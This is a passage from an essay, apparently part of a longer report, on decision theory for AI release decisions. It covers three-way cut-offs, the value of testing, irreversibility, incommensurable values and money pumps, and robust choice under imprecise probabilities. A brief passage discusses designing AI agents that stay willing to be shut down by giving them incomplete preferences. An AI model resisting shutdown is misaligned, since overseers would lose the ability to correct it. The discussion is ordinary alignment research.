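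Analysts have used these methods on real and quite different values. Keeney questioned the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and built a utility function that weighed running short of blood against letting it expire. Yntema and Klem built utility functions for 20 US Air Force pilots, who judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They compared the landing each pilot chose from each of 40 pairs with the one his utility function implied, and considered the results satisfactory. *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs* (Keeney, 1975) uses a single function to cover eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated.

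This work shows that someone willing to answer the questions can put very different goods on one scale. It is weaker evidence that the answers would be reliable for AI, because the pilots had a lot of experience landing in varied conditions, and nobody has comparable experience trading new medicines against the risk of an engineered pandemic.

### Solving the release case

With *w* = 1, the three options in the release case have these expected values:

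- general release: 100 − 1,000*p*
- limited release: 60 − 200*p*
- delay: 0

General release is better than limited release when 800*p* is less than 40, or *p* is below 0.05. Limited release is better than delay when *p* is below 0.30. The company should therefore choose general release when *p* is below 0.05, limited release when it is between 0.05 and 0.30, and delay when it is above 0.30.

| *p* | General release | Limited release | Delay | Best option |
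|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 0 | general or limited |
| 0.08 | 20 | 44 | 0 | limited |
| 0.10 | 0 | 40 | 0 | limited |
| 0.30 | −200 | 0 | 0 | limited or delay |

At the best estimate of 0.08, limited release is worth more than twice as much as general release. The binary threshold of 0.10 permits general release here, which would leave the company 24 points worse off than with limited release. General release and delay are equally good at 0.10, so this would be the right threshold if they were the only two options, but it is a mistake to use it when limited release is also available.

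A limit on expected harm does better but still gives some wrong answers. A limit of 50 points correctly allows general release up to *p* = 0.05. It allows limited release only up to *p* = 0.25, although limited release remains the best option up to 0.30. Any single limit will have this problem, because the amount of harm worth accepting depends on the benefit, and the two releases bring different benefits.

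The three-way answer requires no new logic, as in Derner's scheme for robots. A middle option creates a middle band only if it keeps enough benefit for the harm it risks. If limited release still risked 200 points of harm, it would need more than 20 points of benefit to be the best choice at some value of *p*. With only 15 points, it would never be the best choice, and the company should go back to a single cut-off at 0.10.

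### Cut-offs from the costs of error

Engineers reached similar rules through work on character recognition. Chow (1957) studied machines that could reject characters too unclear to identify. Chow assigned a loss to each error, rejection and correct reading, and looked for the rule with the lowest average loss.

Suppose there are two possible characters, and the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct reading and *c* for a rejection. If *q* is the probability that the character is the first of the two, the expected penalty is 1 − *q* for naming the first and *q* for naming the second. The machine should therefore reject the character when both of these are higher than *c*, which means when *q* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it should reject when *q* is between 0.2 and 0.8. If *c* is more than 0.5, it should always guess.

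As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the machine does not need the exact probability to follow this rule. It makes the same decision whether *q* is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, the company in the release case only needs to know whether *p* is below 0.05, above 0.30 or in between.

Yao's model of three-way decisions generalises the rule to mistakes that are not equally bad. Applying it to the release case means comparing each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. If the AI model is safe, limited release is 40 points worse than general release. If it is dangerous, limited release is 140 points worse than delay.

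| Option | Loss if the model is safe | Loss if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 0 | 900 |
| Limited release | 40 | 140 |
| Delay | 100 | 0 |

Using Yao's formulas, as Derner gives them, the company should choose general release when the probability that the model is safe is at least

(900 − 140) / [(900 − 140) + (40 − 0)] = 760/800 = 0.95

and delay when that probability is at most

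(140 − 0) / [(140 − 0) + (100 − 40)] = 140/200 = 0.70

These are the same cut-offs as before, since a 0.95 probability of safety is a 0.05 probability of danger. The losses determine the cut-offs, so anyone who objects to 0.05 has to say which loss is wrong.

However, the rules depend on accurate probabilities. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data and therefore inexact. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites evidence that on real data it is better to set the cut-offs from a classifier's record of correct and false detections. This remedy requires many past cases with known outcomes, which a bank screening loans has but a company deciding whether to release a new kind of model lacks.

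Derner's experiments show that a sound decision rule can fail when its probability estimate is crude. One version of the program asked a language model the same question ten times and based its probability on the vote. The votes were often unanimous, and a unanimous vote always gives the same probability. If that probability is too low to justify acting, the robot never acts. With two of the six model configurations, the robot carried out none of the clear instructions for this reason. On an outside set of test instructions, the average loss with these two was 0.49 per instruction. It fell to 0.13 and 0.09 when the program also used graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. The losses assigned to mistakes were the same throughout.

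### What a test is worth

A company that is unsure can also look for more evidence before it decides, and expected utility theory can be used to calculate how much that evidence is worth. Suppose a perfect test would reveal whether the model is dangerous. There is a 92% chance that the test would find it safe, in which case the company would choose general release and gain 100 points. Otherwise the company would delay and get 0. Its expected value with the test is 0.92 × 100 = 92, compared with 44 for limited release without it, so the test is worth up to 48 points. Even if waiting for the result halved the benefit of release, waiting would still be slightly better, at 46 points.

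Real tests make mistakes. A test that flags 90% of dangerous models might also flag 10% of safe ones. If it flags the company's model, *p* rises from 0.08 to about 0.44 and the company should delay. If it does not, *p* falls to about 0.01 and the company should choose general release. The expected value with this test is 75.6 points, so the test is worth about 32 points.

A weaker test may be worth nothing. If it flags 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, *p* moves to about 0.12 after a flag and about 0.055 otherwise. Limited release is the best option in both cases, so the test provides evidence but can't change the company's decision. A developer can use this calculation to decide which evaluations to pay for, and may find that several cheap tests are worth less than one expensive trial.

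I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proof assumes that the person updates their probabilities in the standard way. Evidence about AI is rarely free, because tests take money and time.

*Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions* (Yao, 2013) builds these costs into a series of decisions. A doctor treats some patients at once, sends others home and orders further tests for the rest. Each later round costs more than the rough first look, and at the last round the doctor must either treat each remaining patient or send them home. Testing in rounds saves money if the early rounds settle most cases, but starting with the final test is cheaper if most patients end up needing it. AI developers may be moving into this second situation,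 since Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped providing reassurance once its models could pass most of them.

In this scheme the middle choice is temporary, but the company could keep a limited release in place permanently and it would still be the best option at *p* = 0.08. Anything the company learns from the limited group of users is a further benefit, which matters most when the alternative is irreversible.

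### Decisions that cannot be undone

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible choices like this one, using the development of wild land as their example. They showed that if better information is on the way, an irreversible step has a disadvantage beyond its expected harm, because it removes the chance to act on that information. This holds even for someone who is neutral about risk.

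The release case can illustrate this if its benefits and harms are split equally between two periods and the company learns after the first whether the model is dangerous. Suppose *p* = 0.04, where general release is the best option in the original version, and the company can always widen or withdraw a limited release.

If general release is reversible, the company expects 30 points from it in the first period. In the second, the company continues the release if the model is safe and withdraws the model otherwise, which adds 0.96 × 50 = 48 points, for a total of 78. Starting with limited release brings 26 points in the first period and the same 48 in the second, for a total of 74, so general release is still the better start.

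If general release is irreversible, the company cannot withdraw a dangerous model, and the total for general release falls by 18 points to 60. Limited release still gives 74, so it is now the better first step. The whole drop comes from losing the option to withdraw the model, since the probability and the harms are unchanged. The cut-off between general and limited release falls from 0.05 to about 0.024.

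The effect arises only if new information arrives between the periods. Otherwise, the company has no reason to change course and loses nothing by being unable to. Delay can also be irreversible, as it is for a patient who dies before a drug arrives. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports keeping options open, which does not always mean waiting. In this example, a limited release is better for the company than delay because it brings some benefit in the meantime and the company can still withdraw the model.

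### One probability and one set of weights

All of these calculations start from a single value of *p*. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on how to produce such a number. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. For catastrophic risks, experts disagree about how harm could occur and about the values of the most important quantities. Jackson and colleagues describe one method that gives assessors a band of risk levels instead of a single probability.

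Expected utility theory makes little use of a range of probabilities. Under the theory, a company whose best estimate of *p* is 0.08 should choose limited release, whether that estimate rests on decades of records or on a guess. The quality of the evidence matters only for deciding whether to collect more. Yet the company's defensible range for *p* includes values below 0.05, where general release would be best. An assessor may also have overlooked some way the model could cause harm, in which case even a careful estimate of *p* covers only the harms the assessor identified.

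The weights are also hard to obtain. In 1975 Keeney called quantifying the decision-maker's preferences the weakest link in the procedure, and Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, still listed 12 important mistakes that people frequently make. Liu, Yao and Li likewise call estimating losses a main difficulty for three-way decisions.

Better interviews could reduce these errors for one person, but a release affects many people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a separate utility scale for each person but no way to compare units between people. If some people think a point of harm should cancel three points of benefit, their cut-offs are about 0.017 and 0.10, each a third of the company's. They can satisfy every axiom and still disagree with the company about whether to release the model.

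## Incommensurable values and options on a par

Expected utility theory requires a person to settle on an exchange rate between benefit and harm. Setting *w* at either 1 or 3 gives a complete ranking of the company's three options, but someone may find both figures reasonable and see no grounds for choosing between them. Some philosophers think this person has made no mistake, because certain pairs of options cannot be placed in a complete ranking.

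### Values without a common unit

Philosophers use "incommensurable" both for values that share no unit of measurement and for options that nobody can rank. People can rank some options without a common unit. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, judges that a lifetime achievement adds more to a person's well-being than apple pie. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a shopper choosing between bundles of fruit. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but whether three apples and four oranges rank above one apple and seven oranges depends on the shopper's preferences.

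### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for unranked options starts from cases like one described by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang calls the reasoning the small-improvement argument. Applied to how good each career would be, it goes as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, with higher pay for example, is better than the original legal career.
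3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, which premise 3 denies. So they are not equally good.
5. The original careers are therefore neither better, worse nor equally good.

The idea is older than the current debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

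The simplest objection to the argument is that one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and the person can't tell which. Paul Forrester defends a view of this kind. Chang replies with choices in which the chooser is the authority on how the options compare. A diner tries lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. The diner likes the pie more with whipped cream, but still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. There is no further fact about the diner's taste to discover. Someone choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year could be in the same position. Chang accepts that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of a good deal, but concludes that ignorance is not always what makes the choice hard.

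Unlike with desserts, nobody has this sort of authority over what a model will do to strangers, so ignorance is a much more plausible explanation in the AI case.

John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. A large enough pay rise would make the legal career better, but no exact dollar marks the change, so the boundary is vague. For a pay rise in this borderline region, it is false that the musical career is better than the improved legal one, but not false that the legal one is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if one of these two claims is false and the other is not, the other is true. The legal career would then be better, so the case would not be borderline. Broome infers that truly unranked options cannot have a vague boundary. Since the vagueness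 is undeniable, he rejects the unranked options.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes many counterexamples to the collapsing principle and advises caution about the conclusion drawn from it. A more modest argument for vagueness doesn't rely on the principle. Philosophers already accept that evaluative words are vague, and if this vagueness explains the hard cases, they don't need to posit anything more mysterious.

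Raz and Chang both accept the small-improvement argument but draw different conclusions. Raz thinks the two careers are incomparable, and that the person may choose either because there are good reasons for each. Chang thinks they can be compared in a fourth way. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang argues that one small step along the line cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between them, she concludes that they are on a par.

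Critics doubt the small step because similar reasoning would "prove" that everyone is bald, given that one extra hair never seems to make the difference. Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity without relying on the step. On his account, one option is better than another if rationality requires people to prefer it, and two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either.

The disagreement affects what a chooser should do. A chooser who lacks facts has reason to look for more, while one facing a vague term can define it more precisely. Chang argues in the book chapter *Human in the Loop!* that uncertainty, vagueness and incomparability all make it permissible to flip a coin, as far as the options themselves are concerned, but that parity never does. Wang disagrees. Choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona can be hard in the relevant sense, yet a coin seems a perfectly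 good way to decide.

### Rankings from a set of utility functions

Economists represent an incomplete ranking with a set of utility functions, each standing for one acceptable way to weigh the values. One option is better than another only if it has at least as much expected utility under every function and more under at least one. If one option has more expected utility under some functions and less under others, the two are unranked.

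Robert Aumann began this work in 1962 with *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, in which he singled out completeness as perhaps the most questionable axiom. He wrote that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). Aumann showed that, given suitable versions of the other axioms, a single utility function can respect all of a person's preferences, but that function also ranks pairs that the person does not. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can reproduce the person's ranking exactly, including which pairs are left unranked.

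In the release case, each value of *w* from 1 to 3 gives one utility function, benefit minus *w* times harm. These theorems take the probabilities as given, but the company can apply the same test of agreement across its range for *p*. The table shows three of the combinations. "Improved limited release" has 5 extra points of benefit, perhaps from an agreement with a group of hospitals.

| Option | *p* = 0.02, *w* = 1 | *p* = 0.08, *w* = 1 | *p* = 0.20, *w* = 3 |
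|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 80 | 20 | −500 |
| Limited release | 56 | 44 | −60 |
| Improved limited release | 61 | 49 | −55 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

General release is better than limited release in the first column and worse in the second, so the two are unranked. They remain unranked when limited release gains 5 points, as in the small-improvement argument. Limited release would have to gain 24 points to be at least as good as general release throughout both ranges. Delay is worst in the first column and best in the third, so none of the company's three original options ranks above another.

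Most of this trouble comes from uncertainty about *p*. If the company knew that *p* was 0.08, limited release would be the best option for every *w* from 1 to 3. As *w* rose, the value of limited release would fall from 44 to 12, and that of general release from 20 to −140. Limited release is best across this range of *w* whenever *p* is between 0.05 and 0.10, so people whose weights for harm differ by up to a factor of three should still agree on what to do.

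At *p* = 0.03, by contrast, the better option depends on the values. General release leads 70 to 54 if *w* is 1 and trails 10 to 42 if *w* is 3, so the choice would be hard even for someone who knew *p* exactly. A company that blames a hard choice on conflicting values should first check whether better evidence would make it easy.

The method's boundaries are also more precise than anyone could justify. The 24-point boundary depends on the ends of the ranges, and nobody can say why *w* may be 3 but not 3.1. The model may also not fit how people choose, because it drops completeness but keeps transitivity, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, finds departures from both in its data.

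The test of agreement can rank two plans even when their outcomes are on a par, as a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare shows. Suppose general and limited release are on a par, and the company will toss a coin to choose between them. Under the first plan, heads means general release and tails means limited release. The second plan reverses this and adds 5 points to either outcome. However the coin lands, the two plans' outcomes are on a par, so it's hard to say where the second plan is better. Yet every utility function in the set gives the second plan 5 more points on average, and Hare thinks the company should choose it.

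### The money pump

A well-known objection is that gaps in a ranking can lead a person to end up with a worse option than one they gave up. Suppose the company plans the improved limited release. Someone proposes general release instead, and since neither plan is better, the company switches and lets the hospital agreement lapse. Before the launch, someone else proposes a limited release without the agreement. Again neither plan is better, and the company switches. Its new plan is 5 points worse than its first one at every value of *p* and *w*. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because a trader could profit from someone who kept accepting such swaps.

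The company's preferences do not force it to make either swap, so the sequence shows only that it might lose. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to show that someone with gaps in their ranking can be bound to lose. The argument begins with the simple pump. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one swap must be irrational. It must be the first, because by the second the first plan is gone and the company is choosing between two unranked plans. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what happens later, the first swap is irrational even if the company would have stopped there. Gustafsson concludes that a rational chooser never passes up an option if doing so might bring something worse and could not bring anything better.

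This precaution prevents the simple pump but creates a new one. Suppose the company could have a limited release with 65, 62 or 60 points of benefit, or a general release with 100 or 95. Every limited version is unranked against every general version. The company knows in advance that it will face these choices:

| Step | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | limited release, 62 | goes to step 2 |
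| 2 | limited release, 60 | goes to step 3 |
| 3 | general release, 100 | goes to step 4 |
| 4 | general release, 95 | limited release, 65 |

The company reasons backwards. At step 4 it might choose either option. If it declined at step 3, it could end up with the poorer general release and could not get anything better than the richer one, so it would accept. Step 2 is then a choice between limited release at 60 and general release at 100, and the company might choose either. If it declined at step 1, it could end up with 60 instead of 62 and could not get anything that ranks above 62. So it accepts at step 1 and ends up with the limited release at 62, though it could have had the same release at 65 by declining every offer.

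Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that the company can avoid all such losses with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, a company that has given up the improved limited release cannot later accept the plain version, so it keeps general release. In the longer pump, it can safely decline at step 1, because the policy then rules out the limited release at 60. If it also declines general release at 100, the policy rules out the version at 95. The company ends up with either general release at 100 or limited release at 65, and nothing on offer was better than either.

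Thornley argues that the policy never makes the company act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the company knows which offers are coming. Without that knowledge, the company might still lose, but the loss would be due to its lack of foresight.

Gustafsson anticipates this kind of answer and objects that it treats a sunk cost as a reason, since the improved plan is no longer available at the second swap and it should not matter that the company once turned it down. One reply comes from Broome's view, on which choosing law over music is also a decision against every less attractive career in music, and a person who later takes one of those has to disown the earlier choice. Chang replies that committing to an option can create new reasons to stay with it.

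A company has a more ordinary reason to follow Thornley's policy, which is that the policy prevents losses. It can adopt the policy in advance and needs little more than a written list of rejected plans to follow it. This fully answers Gustafsson only if it can be rational to keep to a policy when the choice at hand, considered alone, gives no reason to. Either way, it shows that gaps in a ranking need not lead to losses in practice.

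Simply refusing to switch without a clear improvement would not work as well. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley points out that this rule can miss gains. If a company starts with plain limited release and can reach the improved version only through general release, it would refuse the switch to general release and so never reach the improved version.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) sets a standard that covers such cases. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen proposes a rule for choosing over time that is meant to make an agent opportunistic. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites both replies as reasons to doubt that rational agents must have complete preferences.

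Petersen is interested in AI agents that would remain willing to be shut down, which might be easier to design if the agents' preferences had gaps. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. This is a serious problem if the gaps are supposed to keep affecting the agent's behavior, but it matters less to a company that only wants to avoid waste.

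### AI agents and hard choices

Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that AI agents face two problems with unranked options. They cannot recognise a hard choice (the identification problem), and even if they could, they could not resolve it by deliberating, as people sometimes do (the resolution problem).

The identification problem comes from the way engineers design systems with several objectives. One method combines the objectives into a single score. A self-driving car typically rates each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best score. For any two paths, either one is better or they are equal. Another method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Researchers used it to compare hundreds of policies for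 distributing donated livers in the United States, and left the choice among the remaining policies to the people responsible.

This test can give the same result whether one option is clearly best, two are unranked, or two are exactly equal. General release always has more benefit and more expected harm than limited release, which has more of both than delay, so all three options survive at any *p* above zero. They survive at *p* = 0.001, where general release is clearly best for every *w* in the range. They also survive at *p* = 0.03, where general and limited release are unranked, and at *p* = 0.05 with *w* fixed at 1, where the two are exactly equal.

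Language models complicate the analysis of hard choices because they readily describe a choice as hard. Wang doubts that a model giving advice is choosing at all, since it has no stake in the options and is producing text about them. *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, 2026) describes research in which chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult but made the same decision in almost every trial. They always put human safety ahead of the environment, education and employment. Harvard's Ash Center reports that people in earlier research chose roughly at random when truly undecided.

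The chatbots' consistency suggests that they already had a ranking, despite what they wrote about difficulty, but a chooser with a fixed rule for breaking ties would behave the same way. Wang argues more generally that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an unranked pair from a tie.

This also causes trouble in training, where developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer and train models on the answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises this method because it doesn't let people answer that the two are incomparable. A perfectly rational person who is forced to pick can look inconsistent. In Wang's holiday example, someone who chooses Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after further thought, and the data look the same in each case. An extra answer for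 "incomparable" would help only if people could distinguish it from indifference and uncertainty, which Wang thinks would be hard on a large scale.

As a possible solution, Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If all of them favour the same option, the agent chooses it. If they disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. The reward models here play the role of the set of utility functions. With one model at *w* = 1 and another at *w* = 3, the agent would choose limited release at *p* = 0.08 and report a hard choice at *p* = 0.03. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than one model. Someone would also have to decide which weights to include, and a wider range would make more choices count as hard.

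The resolution problem would remain. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as forming a preference through deliberation where the agent had none. Flipping a coin selects an option but leaves the agent without a preference. People can rethink what they want, while AI systems that modify their own objectives do so within a framework that humans designed. Wang isn't sure that removing this limit is wise, because an agent that can rewrite its objectives may adopt dangerous ones. The alternatives are to let the agent pick arbitrarily or to hand the choice to a person.

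### Chang's parity model

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par and ask a person to choose. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project to build such systems, led by Chang with the roboticist Nick Hawes. In its main example, a hiring system ranks candidates by criteria set by the employer. When two candidates are on a par, the system refers them to the hiring committee, which decides what matters most in this case. The committee's answer settles the choice and changes how the system treats later candidates. The team is also working on an app to help people identify and think through hard choices in their own lives.

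The project had one year of funding from a UK government AI safety grant and used simplified "toy" models. Neither Oxford's account nor Cherwell's February interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), gives trial results, so there is no evidence yet that such a system can reliably find the hard cases, or that people make better decisions when it does.

The interviewer raised the objection that if AI goes wrong only in hard cases, most of its decisions will be fine. One could add that when two options are on a par, neither is a bad choice. Chang answered with the example of parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Their choices may be good, but a child who always follows them never becomes the author of their own life. An AI that imposes a ranking also misrepresents people's values on a large scale. This reply is mostly about who chooses, and gives little reason to expect worse outcomes.

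Wang agrees that current systems miss hard choices but finds Chang's case for the remedy incomplete. Chang does not say which kinds of AI she means, and people have long let ordinary software make decisions without requiring it to recognise parity. Referring every hard choice to a person would also defeat the purpose of some systems. A self-driving car that kept handing control back to its passenger could be dangerous.

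### When people already make the decision

In the release case, people already make the decision and have weeks to do it, so speed is rarely an obstacle. But a framework that tells a machine to ask a human leaves those people with no one else to ask. They still have Chang's advice about how people should choose. She says that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can commit to an option, and the commitment gives them a new reason to favour it. The company might commit to caution, choose limited release, and treat that commitment as a reason in later decisions.

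Committing to one of two options on a par works best for choices about one's own life. Someone who commits to philosophy over law bears most of the consequences. A company that commits to general release exposes other people to the harm, and it is unclear why its commitment should give those people a reason to accept the risk, especially as they may have committed to something else. Chang's hiring committee at least acts for the firm that will employ the candidate, whereas a developer's board has no comparable standing to act for the public.

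A company could also claim that two options are on a par to excuse choosing the one it already wanted. The small-improvement argument provides a partial check. If general and limited release are on a par, a slightly larger benefit from one should not decide between them. A board that calls the choice hard, but switches to general release when the revenue forecast rises a little, was probably treating the options as nearly equal on a single scale. The board should then be able to state that scale and the *w* it implies.

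## Sets of probabilities and robust choice

Expected utility theory requires the company to act on a single value of *p*, but other theories let it keep the full range of values it can defend and choose by a rule designed for ranges.

### Why an assessor might keep a range

An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities, used when the evidence does not single out one. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies the idea to regulating AI developers and gives ambiguity, partial ignorance and conflicting evidence as reasons to use it. Statisticians call the set a credal set and usually require it to include its endpoints and every weighted average of its members. The release case has only one uncertain event, so the set is the interval from 0.02 to 0.20.

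Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the model is dangerous. Someone whose probability is exactly 0.08 would buy the ticket for anything under 8 cents and sell it for anything over. An assessor with the range 0.02 to 0.20 would buy below 2 cents and sell above 20, and could reasonably refuse to trade at any price in between.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that fit a range of probabilities better than a single one. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single probability fits both. These people seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they do not know.

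A defender of single probabilities could tell the company to average over its range, but the average depends on how the company weights the figures. If it gives every figure from 0.02 to 0.20 equal weight, the average is 0.11. If it gives every doubling equal weight, so that the range from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as much as the range from 0.10 to 0.20, the average is about 0.08. At *w* = 3, the company should delay at 0.11 and choose limited release at 0.08, so its decision would depend on an arbitrary choice of weights.

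### Four rules

Call a probability admissible if it is in the set. There are several ways to choose when the admissible probabilities disagree:

- Maximality: reject an option only if some other option is at least as good on every admissible probability and better on at least one.
- Maximin: choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.
- Minimax regret: at each admissible probability, an option's regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best option. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
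- A weighted mix, often named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz: give each option's worst case a weight *α* and its best case a weight 1 − *α*, and choose the option with the highest total.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) credits maximality to Peter Walley and this form of maximin to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

These figures are for the release case with *w* fixed at 1. Each option's value changes at a steady rate as *p* rises, so the extremes all fall at the ends of the range.

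| Option | Value at *p* = 0.02 | Value at *p* = 0.20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 80 | −100 | 120 |
| Limited release | 56 | 20 | 24 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Limited release is better than delay by at least 20 points at every probability in the range, so maximality rules out delay. It permits the other two options, because each is better than the other at one end of the range. The company should choose limited release under both maximin and minimax regret.

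If *w* also ranges from 1 to 3, there is a set of utility functions as well as a set of probabilities. The values depend only on the product *wp*, which ranges from 0.02 to 0.6.

| Option | Value at *wp* = 0.02 | Value at *wp* = 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 80 | −500 | 500 |
| Limited release | 56 | −60 | 60 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Maximality does not rule out any option. Delay has the best worst case, so a company that follows maximin delays. A company that follows minimax regret chooses limited release, because the largest regret from limited release is 60 points, while delay could mean missing 80 points of benefit. These regrets are measured in benefit points. If the company used harm points instead, the largest regrets would be about 167, 24 and 80, and it would still choose limited release.

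Under the weighted mix, the company should choose general release if *α* is below about 0.05, limited release if it is between 0.05 and 0.48, and delay if it is higher. With equal weights on the best and worst cases, delay beats limited release by 2 points. In this example, choosing *α* amounts to choosing a single probability, because a high *wp* is the worst case for both kinds of release. Maximin, for instance, gives the same answer as setting *p* to 0.20 and *w* to 3. The two approaches can give different answers when some options do worst at one end of the range and others do worst at the other end.

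Maximality can permit even an option that is never the best. Limited release is an example in the earlier variant, where it brings only 15 points of benefit. With *w* at 1, it would still score 11 points to delay's 0 at *p* = 0.02, and at *p* = 0.20 it would lose 25 points while general release would lose 100. No single alternative beats it at every admissible probability, so maximality permits it. Isaac Levi's stricter rule, E-admissibility, would exclude limited release because it keeps only options that are best on at least one admissible probability.

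All of these rules compare expected values, so they protect the company against being wrong about *p* but not against bad luck. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* points out that such rules may accept a known but severe risk. When *w* is 1, limited release has a worst-case expected value of 20 points, but at *p* = 0.20 that average includes a one-in-five chance of losing 140 points.

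The evidence does not settle which rule the company should use. Someone who might die in an attack has reason to want maximin, while a patient waiting for a drug has reason to care about the regret of delay. The choice of rule is therefore a value judgement, like the choice of *w*, and it can matter as much. A board that sees the tables first can pick whichever rule gives the result it wants, limited release or delay, so it should commit to a rule beforehand.

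### Robust Decision Making

A company doesn't have to take its list of options as given. Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed for long-term policy, uses a range of possible futures mainly to find better options. It usually goes like this:

1. Planners and the people affected agree on goals, candidate plans and the quantities they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model of hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future combines different values of the uncertain quantities, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
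3. Analysts search for the conditions under which each plan fails. One algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, looks for simple descriptions of a cluster of failures.
4. Planners change the plan to deal with those conditions, often by adding signposts, which are observable events that trigger a change of course. Then they test it again.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using this kind of modeling in AI governance and illustrates it with the board game Othello. A player who prepares only for the opponent's most likely sequence of moves has to improvise after the first surprise. The player could instead test a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, on billions of games. The player would then learn that it works badly in the endgame and could prepare another strategy for that stage.

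In the release case, suppose a plan fails if its value falls below zero. Limited release fails when *wp* is above 0.30, which requires a fairly dangerous model and a heavy weight on harm. The company might respond by adopting a signpost and withdrawing the model at the first sign of serious misuse. If that cuts the harm from a dangerous model from 200 points to 80, limited release is worth at least 12 points across the whole range. Maximality then rules out delay, and limited release is also the best option under maximin, so maximin and minimax regret no longer conflict. The company still needs evidence that it would notice the misuse in time.

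Counting the futures in which a plan fails can implicitly assign them probabilities. If the analysts space their futures evenly between 0.02 and 0.20 for *p* and between 1 and 3 for *w*, the original limited release fails in about 26% of them. If they space *p* by equal ratios instead, it fails in about 13%. Calling a plan robust because it succeeds in most futures therefore relies on how the analysts spaced them. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad raise a similar worry that the philosophical case for robust plans may tacitly rely on the probabilities it is supposed to do without.

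### Applications to AI policy

The fullest application to AI is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study of economic policy. Its model separates horizontal automation, which displaces human labour, from vertical automation, which improves already automated processes. Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures that differed in the speed of automation, productivity gains and how far tasks complement each other. He 

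judged each package by growth in income and inequality, regret compared with the best package, and how often it reached its target.

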